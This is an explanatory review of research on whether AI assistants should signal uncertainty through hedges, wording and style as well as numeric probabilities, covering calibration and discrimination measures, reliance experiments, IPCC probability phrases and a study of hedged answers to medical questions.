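# Should AI assistants signal uncertainty through style as well as stated probabilities?

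## What uncertainty signals are and how to tell whether they work

An uncertainty signal is any part of an AI assistant's answer that indicates how likely the answer is to be wrong. Assistants built on large language models (programs that write by predicting the next piece of text) often produce wrong answers in the same fluent prose as right ones, so ordinary wording gives a user little warning. Suppose someone asks when the Suez Canal opened. The assistant could give the same answer in five ways:

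- "The Suez Canal opened in 1869."
- "The Suez Canal opened in 1869. I'm 70% sure."
- "I'm not certain, but I think the Suez Canal opened in 1869."
- "The Suez Canal opened in 1869," with the year shaded orange on the screen.
- "The Suez Canal opened in, um, 1869," spoken aloud.

The plain answer carries no signal. The "70%" is a stated probability, a number for how likely the answer is to be right. The "I'm not certain", the orange shading and the "um" are style signals. A style signal is any cue to doubt other than a number, including wording, labels, colour, layout, pauses and tone. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I'm not certain, but". A disfluency is a break in smooth delivery, such as an "um" or a long pause.

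### From the model's confidence to the reader's decision

These signals can help only if the model's internal confidence tracks the truth, the signal tracks that confidence, and the reader acts on the signal. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold. Internal confidence here means researchers' estimate of the model's certainty, based on the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, the agreement among its repeated answers, or its reply to a separate question.

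If a model is 95% confident in a wrong date, a signal that accurately reports its confidence will mislead a reader who trusts it. How often this happens depends on the model and the task. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, found that the most accurate model was not the one whose stated confidence best matched its results, and that newer models did not always do better than older ones. Confidence that matches accuracy on one kind of question may also not match it on another. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) tested several current models in October 2026, including Jev 1.13, which picks from a fixed list of answers and attaches a probability to each. On English examination questions, Jev gave its chosen answers an average probability of 92%, and 92% of them were right. On descriptions of patients with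 rare or easily confused diseases, the average was 66% and the accuracy 50%, but there were only 52 such cases, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

Hedging that matches a model's internal confidence is called faithful hedging. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes a common way to score it. Each sentence is rated from 0 to 1 for how decisive it sounds to a person, and the score is 1 minus the average gap between these ratings and the model's confidence in each sentence. A sentence rated 0.9 when the model's confidence is 0.4 scores 0.5. The score doesn't measure accuracy, so a false sentence can score 1 if its wording matches the model's confidence.

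Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that making a model's words match its internal uncertainty is easier than making it know when it is wrong, because the match depends only on the model's internal state and its words, whereas knowing when it is wrong depends on the world. They also judge that current models are far from achieving this match and typically sound confident even when they are internally unsure.

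It can be hard to tell from outside which link has failed. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 Columbia Journalism Review test in which chatbots had to identify news articles from a snippet. ChatGPT answered 67% of the prompts incorrectly and hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. The model may have been confident in its wrong citations, or it may have been unsure without showing it in its wording. Counting hedges cannot distinguish these two faults, which need different remedies.

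Readers may also skip over a hedge, interpret "likely" differently than the designers intended, or heed the warning but have no better answer to use instead.

### Calibration and discrimination

Two measures describe how good a set of confidence judgements is. They apply both to a model's internal confidence and to a reader's guesses about whether the model is right.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Perfect calibration means that, for every level of confidence *p*,

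$$\Pr(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

so that of all the answers held at 70%, 70% are right. The usual measure of how far a set of judgements falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, give it as

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

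Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated by sorting answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and finding the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For example, suppose 60 answers have an average confidence of 90% and 48 of them (80%) are right, while another 40 have an average confidence of 60% and 22 of them (55%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. An ECE of zero means that average confidence matches accuracy in every bin. Overconfidence and underconfidence count equally.

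Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which some papers write as AUROC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, while 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than a coin toss.

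Well-calibrated ratings can still be poor at discriminating between right and wrong answers. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and two readers rate their confidence in each one. Ana knows only the assistant's track record, so she writes "70%" every time. Her ECE is a perfect 0, but her AUC is 0.5, no better than chance, because her ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Ben writes "60%" beside every right answer and "50%" beside every wrong one. His ECE is much worse, at 0.43, but his AUC is a perfect 1. Ben's ratings would be much more useful for deciding which answers to check.

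Real models show milder versions of the same split. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares ways of estimating a model's confidence. When Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated their own confidence, they separated their right answers from their wrong ones about equally well (AUCs of 0.88 and 0.90), but Gemini's calibration error was nearly four times as large (0.138 against 0.036). The paper does not mark the best expected calibration error (ECE) in its tables, because some methods get close to zero by giving all answers nearly the same score, much as Ana does.

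Discrimination matters more for a signal meant to steer people towards right answers and away from wrong ones, and it limits what even a faithful hedge can do. Yona and colleagues found that published AUCs for factual questions mostly lay between 0.70 and 0.85. They calculated that if a model is wrong 25% of the time and tries to reduce that to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it must also withhold 52% of its right answers at an AUC of 0.71, or about 28% at 0.85. That is a strong argument for hedging doubtful answers instead of withholding them. However, the AUCs they collected include those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and newer models can do better. On the 52 difficult cases that Madrid-García and colleagues used, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had an AUC of 0.87, and all 23 diagnoses to which it gave a probability of at least 90% were right.

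### Why lower trust is not better trust

Overreliance is accepting an assistant's answer when it is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting its answer when it is right. As rates:

$$\text{overreliance} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}} \qquad \text{underreliance} = \frac{\text{right answers rejected}}{\text{all right answers}}$$

Almost any warning will reduce overreliance if it makes people warier of everything, so a test of whether the warning helped must also measure how often people still accept correct answers.

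In the earlier example of 100 answers, 70 were right and 30 were wrong. Suppose readers accept 90% of the plain answers and 50% of the hedged ones, knowing only whether each answer is hedged.

| Which answers carry a hedge | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 27 | 70% |
| All 100 | 35 | 15 | 70% |
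| 20 wrong and 10 right | 59 | 19 | 76% |
| 30 picked at random | about 55 | about 23 | 70% |

Hedging every answer cuts the number of wrong answers that readers accept from 27 to 15, but it also raises the number of right answers they reject from 7 to 35. A researcher who counted only the accepted wrong answers would report a success, even though the answers readers accept are no more reliable than before. If a good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, readers make 66 good decisions out of 100 with no hedges and 50 with hedges everywhere, which is no better than tossing a coin.

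With hedges on 20 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, they make 70. The targeting has improved, meaning that the answers that carry a signal coincide more closely with the answers that are wrong. Readers accept 78 answers in all whether the 30 hedges are random or well placed, so their overall level of trust is the same, but only well-placed hedges increase the share of accepted answers that are right.

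The best choice also depends on how much harm each error does. Compared with no hedges, the well-placed hedges lead readers to reject four more right answers and accept eight fewer wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than six times the harm of rejecting a right one, as might be true of a drug dose, hedging every answer does less harm than the well-placed hedges in this example. But this assumes that readers keep heeding a hedge they see on every answer, which is a lot to expect.

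*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns this distinction into a method. It separates the performance people lose by following the AI too often or too seldom from what they lose by following it on the wrong occasions. Blanket warnings can change how often people follow the AI, but people need information about the particular answer to get better at choosing when to follow it.

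Experiments support this concern. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered logic questions and made numerical estimates with advice from a language model. The study tested three additions to the advice, including a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain text. These reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which accounts for both overreliance and underreliance. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared roles for an AI in decision-making and found that an AI playing devil's advocate consistently lowered overreliance and raised underreliance.

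People who simply follow more advice will score better on a measure of appropriate reliance whenever most of the advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised such a measure by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the experiment found no evidence that explanations affected people's willingness to follow right advice differently from their willingness to follow wrong advice.

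### How experiments measure reliance

Most of the evidence comes from versions of the judge-adviser design. The assistant is the adviser, and the participant is the judge, who makes the final decision. In the simplest version, the participant sees a question and the assistant's answer, with or without an uncertainty signal, and then gives their own answer. The researchers know which of the assistant's answers are wrong, so they can count how often participants accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

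A longer version has the participant answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that 20 used it. The extra step solves a real problem. When a participant sees "1869" and answers "1869", they may have taken the assistant's word for it, or they may have known the date already. Guo and colleagues therefore measure reliance only where the two disagree at the start, as the probability that the participant ends up with the AI's answer:

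$$\gamma = \Pr(\text{final answer} = \text{AI's answer} \mid \text{AI's answer} \neq \text{person's own answer})$$

Answering first makes people think before they see the advice. Chatbot users usually have not done that, so these experiments may understate overreliance in ordinary use.

Studies also differ in how they define overreliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) records it only when a participant starts with the right answer and switches to the AI's wrong one. Many studies use a looser definition that also counts participants who start with a wrong answer and stay wrong after bad advice. Overreliance rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

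The outcome a study reports limits what it can establish. An agreement rate, the share of answers on which the participant sides with the assistant, shows how much people follow it but almost nothing about whether they should have. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a case in which the AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. With that same agreement rate, their accuracy can range from 33.3%, if they overrule the AI only when it is right, to 100%, if they overrule it only when it is wrong.

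A general rating question such as "How much do you trust this system?" measures an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis warn that people can express high trust in a system with no sign that they rely on it appropriately. Asking participants to rate how likely each answer is to be right is more informative, because researchers can then compute the participants' ECE and AUC and compare them with the model's.

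Accuracy, the share of final answers that are right, is closest to what users care about, but it depends on what participants know as well as on the quality of the signal. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to rate how likely a model's answer to a multiple-choice question was to be right, then to choose an answer themselves. Participants sided with the model 82% of the time. When the researchers looked only at explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' ratings were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more sharply, but their final answers were no more accurate. The questions were too hard for them, so even when they could tell that an answer was shaky, they had no better one to give. Someone with a search engine might have used the same warning to find a better answer.

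## Verbal probability phrases: what people take words such as "likely" to mean

Even readers who take a hedge seriously may disagree about how much doubt it expresses. "The Suez Canal probably opened in 1869" could suggest a 60% chance to one person and a 90% chance to another. Psychologists were measuring such differences long before people used language models. They worked mostly with forecasts by human experts, so their results are evidence about readers, not about AI systems.

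Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of about 42%. People also give "possible" a higher probability when it describes deafness than when it describes insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common. Even one person may not have a precise meaning in mind. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (2022), a review by Dhami and Mandel, cites a study in which some physicians took "possible" to cover a range of 63 percentage points.

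### Lists that fix a meaning for each phrase

One response is to publish a list that gives each phrase a numerical meaning. Sherman Kent, who co-founded the Office of National Estimates at the US Central Intelligence Agency, proposed such a list for intelligence reports. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) point out in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that Kent's list had gaps in its numbers and was not based on research into how analysts or their readers understood the phrases.

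According to *Words or numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021), intelligence organisations wrote policies for communicating probability after the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 Iraq war, and virtually all of them chose standard phrases. But when Ho and colleagues compared the lists of the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence, they found that the meaning of every phrase differed. A 40% chance was "unlikely" on the American list and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. An 87% chance was "very likely" on the American list, but the British list had no phrase for it.

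The best-studied list belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. A table in each of its reports defines "virtually certain" as a probability above 99%, "very likely" as above 90% and "likely" as above 66%. "About as likely as not" means 33% to 66%, "unlikely" means below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%.

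### How readers understand the IPCC's phrases

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some slightly reworded. For each sentence, participants used a slider to mark the probability they thought the report's authors meant, then the lowest and highest probabilities they might have meant.

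There were four groups. The first had no guidance, and the second could open the IPCC's table at any time. The third saw the official range beside every phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The fourth saw a narrower range, 5 or 10 percentage points wide. The table below gives the median estimates for the first two groups combined, which saw phrases alone, and for the last two combined, which saw a range in the sentence.

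| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate, phrase alone | Median estimate, phrase and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers who saw only the phrases gave estimates for the extreme ones that were too close to 50%. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Printing each phrase's numerical range in the sentence reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's limits from 53% to 41%. Even with "less than 10%" printed beside it, the typical participant put "very unlikely" at 17%.

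The results for the low phrases may have been poor partly because of the sentences that contained them. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" were double negatives, like "it is unlikely that storms will not become stronger". Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that shared a phrase, but *Never Say "Not"* (2011), a reanalysis of the same data by Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, concluded that negative wording harms lay readers' judgements.

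The table of meanings helped little on its own. When people could open it with one click, only 13.5% of the ranges they gave for these four phrases fell entirely within the IPCC's ranges, compared with 6.1% for people without the table. An AI company that explained its assistant's hedges on a help page could expect a similarly small benefit.

Someone who takes "very likely" as 86% and "likely" as 67% is slightly miscalibrated but still knows which claim is safer. Getting the phrases in the wrong order is worse because it damages discrimination, the ability to tell safer claims from riskier ones. 64% of participants reversed at least one pair of phrases when no ranges were printed, and 50% did so even with printed ranges.

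The participants were volunteers from one university community, but the pattern holds far more widely. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a follow-up with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. One group had the IPCC's table and another saw a numerical range beside each phrase. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The printed ranges brought estimates closer to the official meanings, helped people tell the phrases apart, and made interpretations more consistent across languages.

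Ho and colleagues instead tried changing the official meanings to suit readers. They used the numbers that more than 300 Americans had assigned to each phrase outside any sentence, and set the boundary between neighbouring phrases where one began to fit better than the other. By one method, "very likely" came to mean 75–100% and "very unlikely" 0–15%. They then checked the new ranges against British and Australian readers' estimates of the IPCC sentences. About a quarter of the estimates fell within the IPCC's ranges, and between 40% and 50% fell within the new ones. Some of that gain arises simply because wider ranges include more estimates. The wider ranges also make the phrases less precise, since "very likely" starts at 75% instead of 90%.

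### Giving words and wanting numbers

People keep using vague phrases partly because speakers and listeners prefer different formats. Early research, including a 1993 study by Wallsten and colleagues, found that most people prefer to express uncertainty in words but receive it in numbers. Dhami and Mandel call this the preference paradox.

Speakers' preference for words and listeners' preference for numbers seem less paradoxical given their different roles. A speaker seldom has an exact probability in mind, words come more easily, and nobody can hold a forecaster to "quite possible" as they could to "40%". The listener has to make a decision and suffers the consequences of the vagueness. Speakers become more willing to use numbers when more is at stake. Physicians, for instance, are less inclined to choose words over figures when describing a drug's severe side effects than when describing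 its mild ones.

When an AI assistant expresses doubt about its own answer, it is speaking to a user who has to act. This is only a weak reason to offer users numbers, because people don't always make better decisions with the format they prefer.

### Phrases that point in different directions

"There is a small chance of rain" and "It is doubtful that it will rain" can describe the same probability, but the first draws the reader's attention to the rain and the second to the dry weather. Psychologists call this property directionality. They test for it by asking people to finish a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because..." and checking whether the completed sentence gives a reason for a flood or against one.

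*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people in all. In one of them, 481 UK residents read either that an outcome was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. On average, they took "unlikely" to mean 24% and "a small possibility" to mean 19%, so "unlikely" conveyed, if anything, the higher probability. Yet 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the flood would not happen (the area is far from the river), compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". When asked to name a rise in sea level that would fit the phrase, 60% of the "unlikely" group picked one that no climate model on the accompanying graph had produced, compared with 11% of the other group.

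Another of the experiments compared verbal phrases with a numerical range. The 802 participants were told that the IPCC had made a forecast about global warming reaching 3°C, and were asked how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it. The average answer was 42 when the forecast called this warming "unlikely", 59 when it gave "a small probability", and 62 when it gave "a 10–33% probability". About 79% of the people who saw the numerical range said it made them think of the warming happening, against 75% for "a small probability" and 34% for "unlikely". So a low numerical probability, like a positive phrase, draws attention to the event happening.

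In that experiment, the wording affected people's attention but not how concerned they were. In an earlier experiment that Juanchich and colleagues describe, however, players of a computer game were less likely to evacuate an area when a landslide was called "unlikely" than when it was said to have "a small probability".

Whenever an assistant hedges, its choice of words can likewise draw attention to a possible error ("There is a small chance that this date is wrong") or away from it ("It is unlikely that this date is wrong"). The first wording looks better for getting people to check, but these experiments tested forecasts, not answers that readers could look up.

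Speakers can also benefit from their choice of phrase. Dhami and Mandel report that when an improbable event happened, forecasters who had given it "a small chance" lost less credibility than those who had called it "doubtful", although the two phrases were equally informative to listeners.

### The case for numbers

Dhami and Mandel conclude that precise numbers are better than words when something important depends on the message. They argue that phrases vary in meaning, are coarse, and are hard to combine. People use about ten phrases at most, and readers take even those meant for chances below 10% to mean something much higher. People also average and multiply probabilities more accurately when given numbers. They tend to average two numerical forecasts but count two verbal ones, as if two separate reports of "likely" added up to something more certain. This matters for AI assistants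 because a long answer can contain a dozen uncertain claims.

Numbers also make an assistant's calibration easy to check. Nobody can check it for "probably" without first deciding what "probably" means.

Dhami and Mandel argue that people who are bad with numbers, a common objection to numeric probabilities, are also worse than others at interpreting verbal ones. Such people distinguish less sharply between the phrases, and the subject matter sways their interpretations more. Another worry is that expressing doubt openly reduces trust. *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, a Scimex press release, describes a study of COVID statistics with more than 10,000 people in 12 countries. Giving a numeric range slightly lowered trust in the statistics and left trust in their source unchanged, while saying only that the figure could be higher or lower reduced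 both.

The most serious objection to using numbers is that a number can be clear but have no basis, while a vague phrase at least doesn't imply precision. A language model produces "70%" the same way it produces any other word, and patterns in its training text can influence which number it chooses. Ulmer and colleagues counted percentages in several collections of text and found that "100" was exceptionally common in newspaper articles, while "50" appeared far more often in books, Reddit comments and contracts than in scientific papers. They warn that users may think a model's figure is better grounded than it is.

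This is a good argument against uncalibrated numbers but a weaker one for words, because an unfounded "probably" is just as misleading as an unfounded "70%" and harder to catch. Another weakness in the case for numbers is that much of the evidence concerns whether readers recover the probability the writer had in mind, rather than whether they choose well between right and wrong answers. Dhami and Mandel also limit their own claim, writing that verbal phrases may be sufficient and even ideal in most everyday situations.

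### The case for hedging as people do

Ulmer and colleagues propose that assistants learn from the way people express doubt, which they call anthropomimetic (human-imitating) uncertainty. They argue that users will treat chatbots somewhat like people anyway, and will expect from them what they expect from human speakers. They don't want chatbots to seem more human. Most research has taken a different approach. Of 40 papers they surveyed on getting models to express confidence, 61% used numbers and only 16% worked the hedges naturally into the answer.

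They argue in part that vagueness can be informative. A speaker who says "I think so, but I'm not sure" shows that they can't put a figure on their doubt, and "65%" would hide that. They also cite research on trust between people, in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while speakers who hedged kept their listeners' trust better. They want an assistant to use similar phrases for similar levels of confidence in every conversation, and to consider what each user already knows and how much risk that user will accept.

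People hedge for many reasons besides doubt, such as being polite to a superior, softening bad news, or avoiding blame. Dhami and Mandel describe a study in which people had to tell a friend that his or her shares had a 50% chance of losing value. Those who wanted to spare the friend's feelings were more likely to call this "a small probability" than those who only wanted to inform. A listener who knows the speaker can allow for such motives. This is much harder with a model, which has no feelings to spare or reputation to protect but has learned from the writing of people who do.

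Ulmer and colleagues supply some of the best evidence for this objection. They put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and had the models play different roles, such as an employee trying to impress the boss. The questions were the same for every role, but the match between expressed confidence and accuracy varied drastically. In the role of a citizen addressing a monarch, the models almost always expressed uncertainty, because they had learned human deference along with human hedging.

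So imitation would have to be selective, and the habit most worth copying is consistency. Ulmer and colleagues, like Dhami and Mandel, want the same signal to mean the same thing every time. A well-calibrated number already does this, but assistants would need a good deal of training to use words as consistently.

### A phrase with a number beside it

The IPCC experiments favour adding a number to a phrase, as in "probably (about 70%)", over using "probably" alone. Budescu recommends that the IPCC always print a range beside its phrases, and that authors narrow the range where the evidence allows, as in "likely (65–75%)". In the 2009 experiment, the ranges people gave lay wholly inside the IPCC's limits 39% of the time when they saw narrow ranges, and 22% when they saw the official ones.

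Adding numbers in brackets helps only partly. Dhami and Mandel cite a test of the IPCC's list of probability phrases in which the numbers raised agreement with the official meanings from 28% to 54%. Many readers see the number and still use their own sense of the word. Putting the number in a pop-up is worse, since only about half of participants in one study used it.

A verbal phrase can even interfere with the number it accompanies. Forecasters who wrote "unlikely" before "20%" lost more credibility when the event happened than those who put the number first. The European Medicines Agency recommends describing side effects with a word and a frequency, such as "common" followed by "1 in X". Patients who saw that combination estimated a higher risk of side effects from a cancer treatment than patients who saw precise numbers, and they were no more satisfied with the information.

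Some people misread a range by taking its top or bottom to be the most likely value. In one study, nearly half the participants who saw a range waited for more information before deciding, although waiting was costly and they already had a best estimate.

The IPCC experiments can't show whether the phrase adds anything to the number, because no group saw a number alone. The other findings suggest that most of the benefit comes from the number. For an assistant with a calibrated estimate, the safest way to combine the two is to put one figure in the sentence itself, before any hedge.

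### How language models use the phrases

A list of meanings also works only if the writer follows it. Duan, Liu and colleagues, in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), compared the confidence implied by models' hedges with the meanings people give the same phrases, taken from research in psychology and decision science. Scoring each hedge at its human value separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but the models' phrases reflected substantially different levels of confidence from the human ones. Duan and colleagues so built a method, VOCAL, that gives each phrase a confidence value based on how often a model's answers are right when it uses that phrase.

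*Consistent but Miscalibrated*, a July 2026 study by Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, looked at the opposite step, from a number to a phrase. The researchers gave nine models lists of 100 simulated predictions, such as probabilities of 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12 for a catastrophic flood next year. Each model had to pick one of the IPCC's seven phrases for how likely the event was and rate how settled the prediction was on a seven-step scale from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain".

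The main score checks whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers. One version of it is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order}}{\text{all pairs with different phrases}} \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{phrases used}}{7}}$$

with ties counting as half. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call this calibration, but it measures order and so is closer to discrimination. A model that never got the order wrong but used only four of the seven phrases would score 0.76.

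On likelihood, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and chose the same phrase every time it saw the same input. The next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. A separate check compared the models' phrases with reference ranges from the IPCC and other experts. GPT-5.4's phrases were on average 8 percentage points from the middle of the range. The other models in that check were off by 24 to 41 points, mostly because their phrases overstated the likelihood. Most of those were small open models, so their errors are weak evidence about today's leading assistants.

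Every model did badly at describing how settled a prediction was, with none scoring above 0.40 and GPT-5.4 scoring 0.37. They kept to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", even when given the summary statistics. The test may be harsher than it looks, because it penalises unused phrases and a sensible writer might never need "highly uncertain". For an event with a probability near 50%, the standard deviation of the simulated predictions ranged only from under 2 to about 7 percentage points. When the researchers scored the models against the variance of the predictions instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

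GPT-5.4's good result on likelihood shows that it agrees with experts, but its usual audience is not experts. A model that follows the IPCC's list will call a 5% risk "very unlikely", but the typical participant in Budescu and colleagues' experiment who saw those words without a number took them to mean 33%.

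## "I'm not sure, but…": hedged answers to medical questions

A reader can understand a hedge and still not act on it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, measured what people do when an AI assistant hedges. They asked 404 people in the United States eight yes/no medical questions and gave most participants answers from an assistant that was wrong half the time.

### How the experiment worked

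The researchers chose questions that most people couldn't answer from memory and that a search engine wouldn't answer immediately, such as "Can an adult who has not had chickenpox get shingles?" (no) and "Is Spironolactone an FDA-approved drug for treating acne?" (no). Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, a search engine with a built-in language model, generated the assistant's answers in July 2023. It answered four of the eight questions correctly, so someone who always agreed with it would score 50%.

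Chance decided which of four groups each participant joined:

- 104 people saw plain answers, which opened with "Yes" or "No".
- 92 people saw first-person hedges on four of the eight answers, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like...".
- 94 people saw impersonal hedges on four of the eight, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like...".
- 114 people saw no AI answers and never heard about the assistant.

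Everyone could search the internet or use any other source, and the assistant's answers included links. The researchers also told all three AI groups at the start that the system could be wrong even when it sounded convincing. The plain-answer group therefore shows how people behave after a general disclaimer rather than with no warning.

Kim and colleagues collected 656 responses in September 2023 from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They discarded 252, most of them from people who couldn't say afterwards which questions they had answered. They registered the main analyses in advance, but their analysis of overreliance and underreliance was exploratory, so it deserves somewhat less weight.

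### Fewer wrong answers accepted

| Group | Agreement with the assistant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

For the group without AI, "agreement" is how often people gave the same answer as the assistant without having seen it. First-person hedges lowered agreement and raised accuracy compared with plain answers, and both differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, and neither was statistically significant.

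Agreement and accuracy together show which answers people stopped accepting. Let $a_R$ be the share of right answers that people accept and $a_W$ the share of wrong answers that they accept. Half of the assistant's answers were right, and anyone who rejects a wrong answer to a yes/no question ends up with the right one. So

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{a_R + a_W}{2} \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{a_R + (1 - a_W)}{2}$$

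and therefore

$$a_W = \text{agreement} - \text{accuracy} + 0.5 \qquad a_R = \text{agreement} + \text{accuracy} - 0.5$$

With plain answers, $a_W$ is 0.809 − 0.639 + 0.5, or 67%. With first-person hedges it is 0.748 − 0.728 + 0.5, or 52%.

This is an approximation because the published percentages are estimates from statistical models that allow for differences between participants and between questions, and these estimates may not average out the way raw counts do. But Kim and colleagues also analysed the right and wrong answers separately, so we can check the approximation against those results.

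| Group | Wrong answers accepted: derived | Wrong answers accepted: separate analysis | Right answers accepted: derived | Right answers accepted: separate analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 67.0% | 67.0% | 94.8% | 88.5% |
| First-person hedges | 52.0% | 52.2% | 97.6% | 90.2% |
| Impersonal hedges | 59.7% | 59.9% | 95.5% | 88.7% |
| No AI | 34.2% | 35.3% | 82.6% | 77.9% |

The two methods give nearly the same figures for wrong answers. For right answers, the derived figures are 5 to 7 points too high, but under both methods acceptance stayed about the same when the assistant hedged. So first-person hedges reduced overreliance by about 15 points without increasing underreliance, a better result than Bo and colleagues got with disclaimers and highlighting.

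People still relied too much on the assistant when it used first-person hedges. When the assistant was wrong, people who never saw it gave the same wrong answer 35% of the time. Plain answers raised that figure by about 32 points, and first-person hedges removed a little under half of the increase. The group without AI was the most accurate of the four and was faster than the plain-answer group, taking 1.6 minutes per question compared with 2.1.

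The assistant in that experiment was right only about half the time, and a more accurate one would give different results. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the separate analysis, an assistant giving plain answers would have to be right about 75% of the time before people did better with it than without it. One using first-person hedges would have to be right only about 58% of the time. The benefit of hedging would also shrink as the assistant improved. At 90% accuracy, the same hedges would raise people's accuracy by about 3 percentage points, compared with roughly 8 or 9 in the experiment. These figures are illustrative, since people would probably trust a more accurate assistant more.

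### Hedges placed at random

The main limit of the experiment is that Kim and colleagues randomly chose which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was exactly as likely to be right as an unhedged one. They did this on purpose, because they wanted to see how people responded to right and wrong answers both with and without a hedge, and didn't want their results to depend on one method of estimating a model's uncertainty. But it means the experiment tested the effect of making people more cautious, so it leaves open whether people can make good use of hedges that follow the model's confidence.

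Hedging clearly affected how people treated the answers, but because the hedges were placed at random, it made no significant difference to how often people were right. People in the first-person group were right on 75.7% of questions with a hedged answer and 73.6% of those with an unhedged one. In the impersonal group, the figures were 70.3% and 69.4%.

When the assistant was wrong, a hedge raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% in the first-person group and from 32.8% to 48.0% in the impersonal group. When the assistant was right, a hedge lowered their accuracy by 3 or 4 percentage points in the first-person group and by nearly 12 in the impersonal group. Half the hedged answers were right, so the losses cancelled much of the gain.

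Better placement of hedges can avoid those losses. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging only the AI's wrong contributions cut their acceptance from 59% to 34%, with no significant effect on the correct ones. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of 42 were on correct contributions, and acceptance of those contributions fell from 87% to 49%.

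Models' unprompted hedges are closer to random than to perfect at marking wrong answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 64% of hedged answers were wrong, versus 40% of unhedged ones, and that hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. A test with random hedges is therefore more realistic than it sounds.

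### Where the extra accuracy came from

A random hedge carries no information about which answers are wrong. Yet people who saw first-person hedges rejected more wrong answers than people who saw plain answers, and no more right ones. They must have identified the wrong answers some other way, most likely because the hedges prompted them to check more carefully. They could search the internet for a better answer, unlike the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

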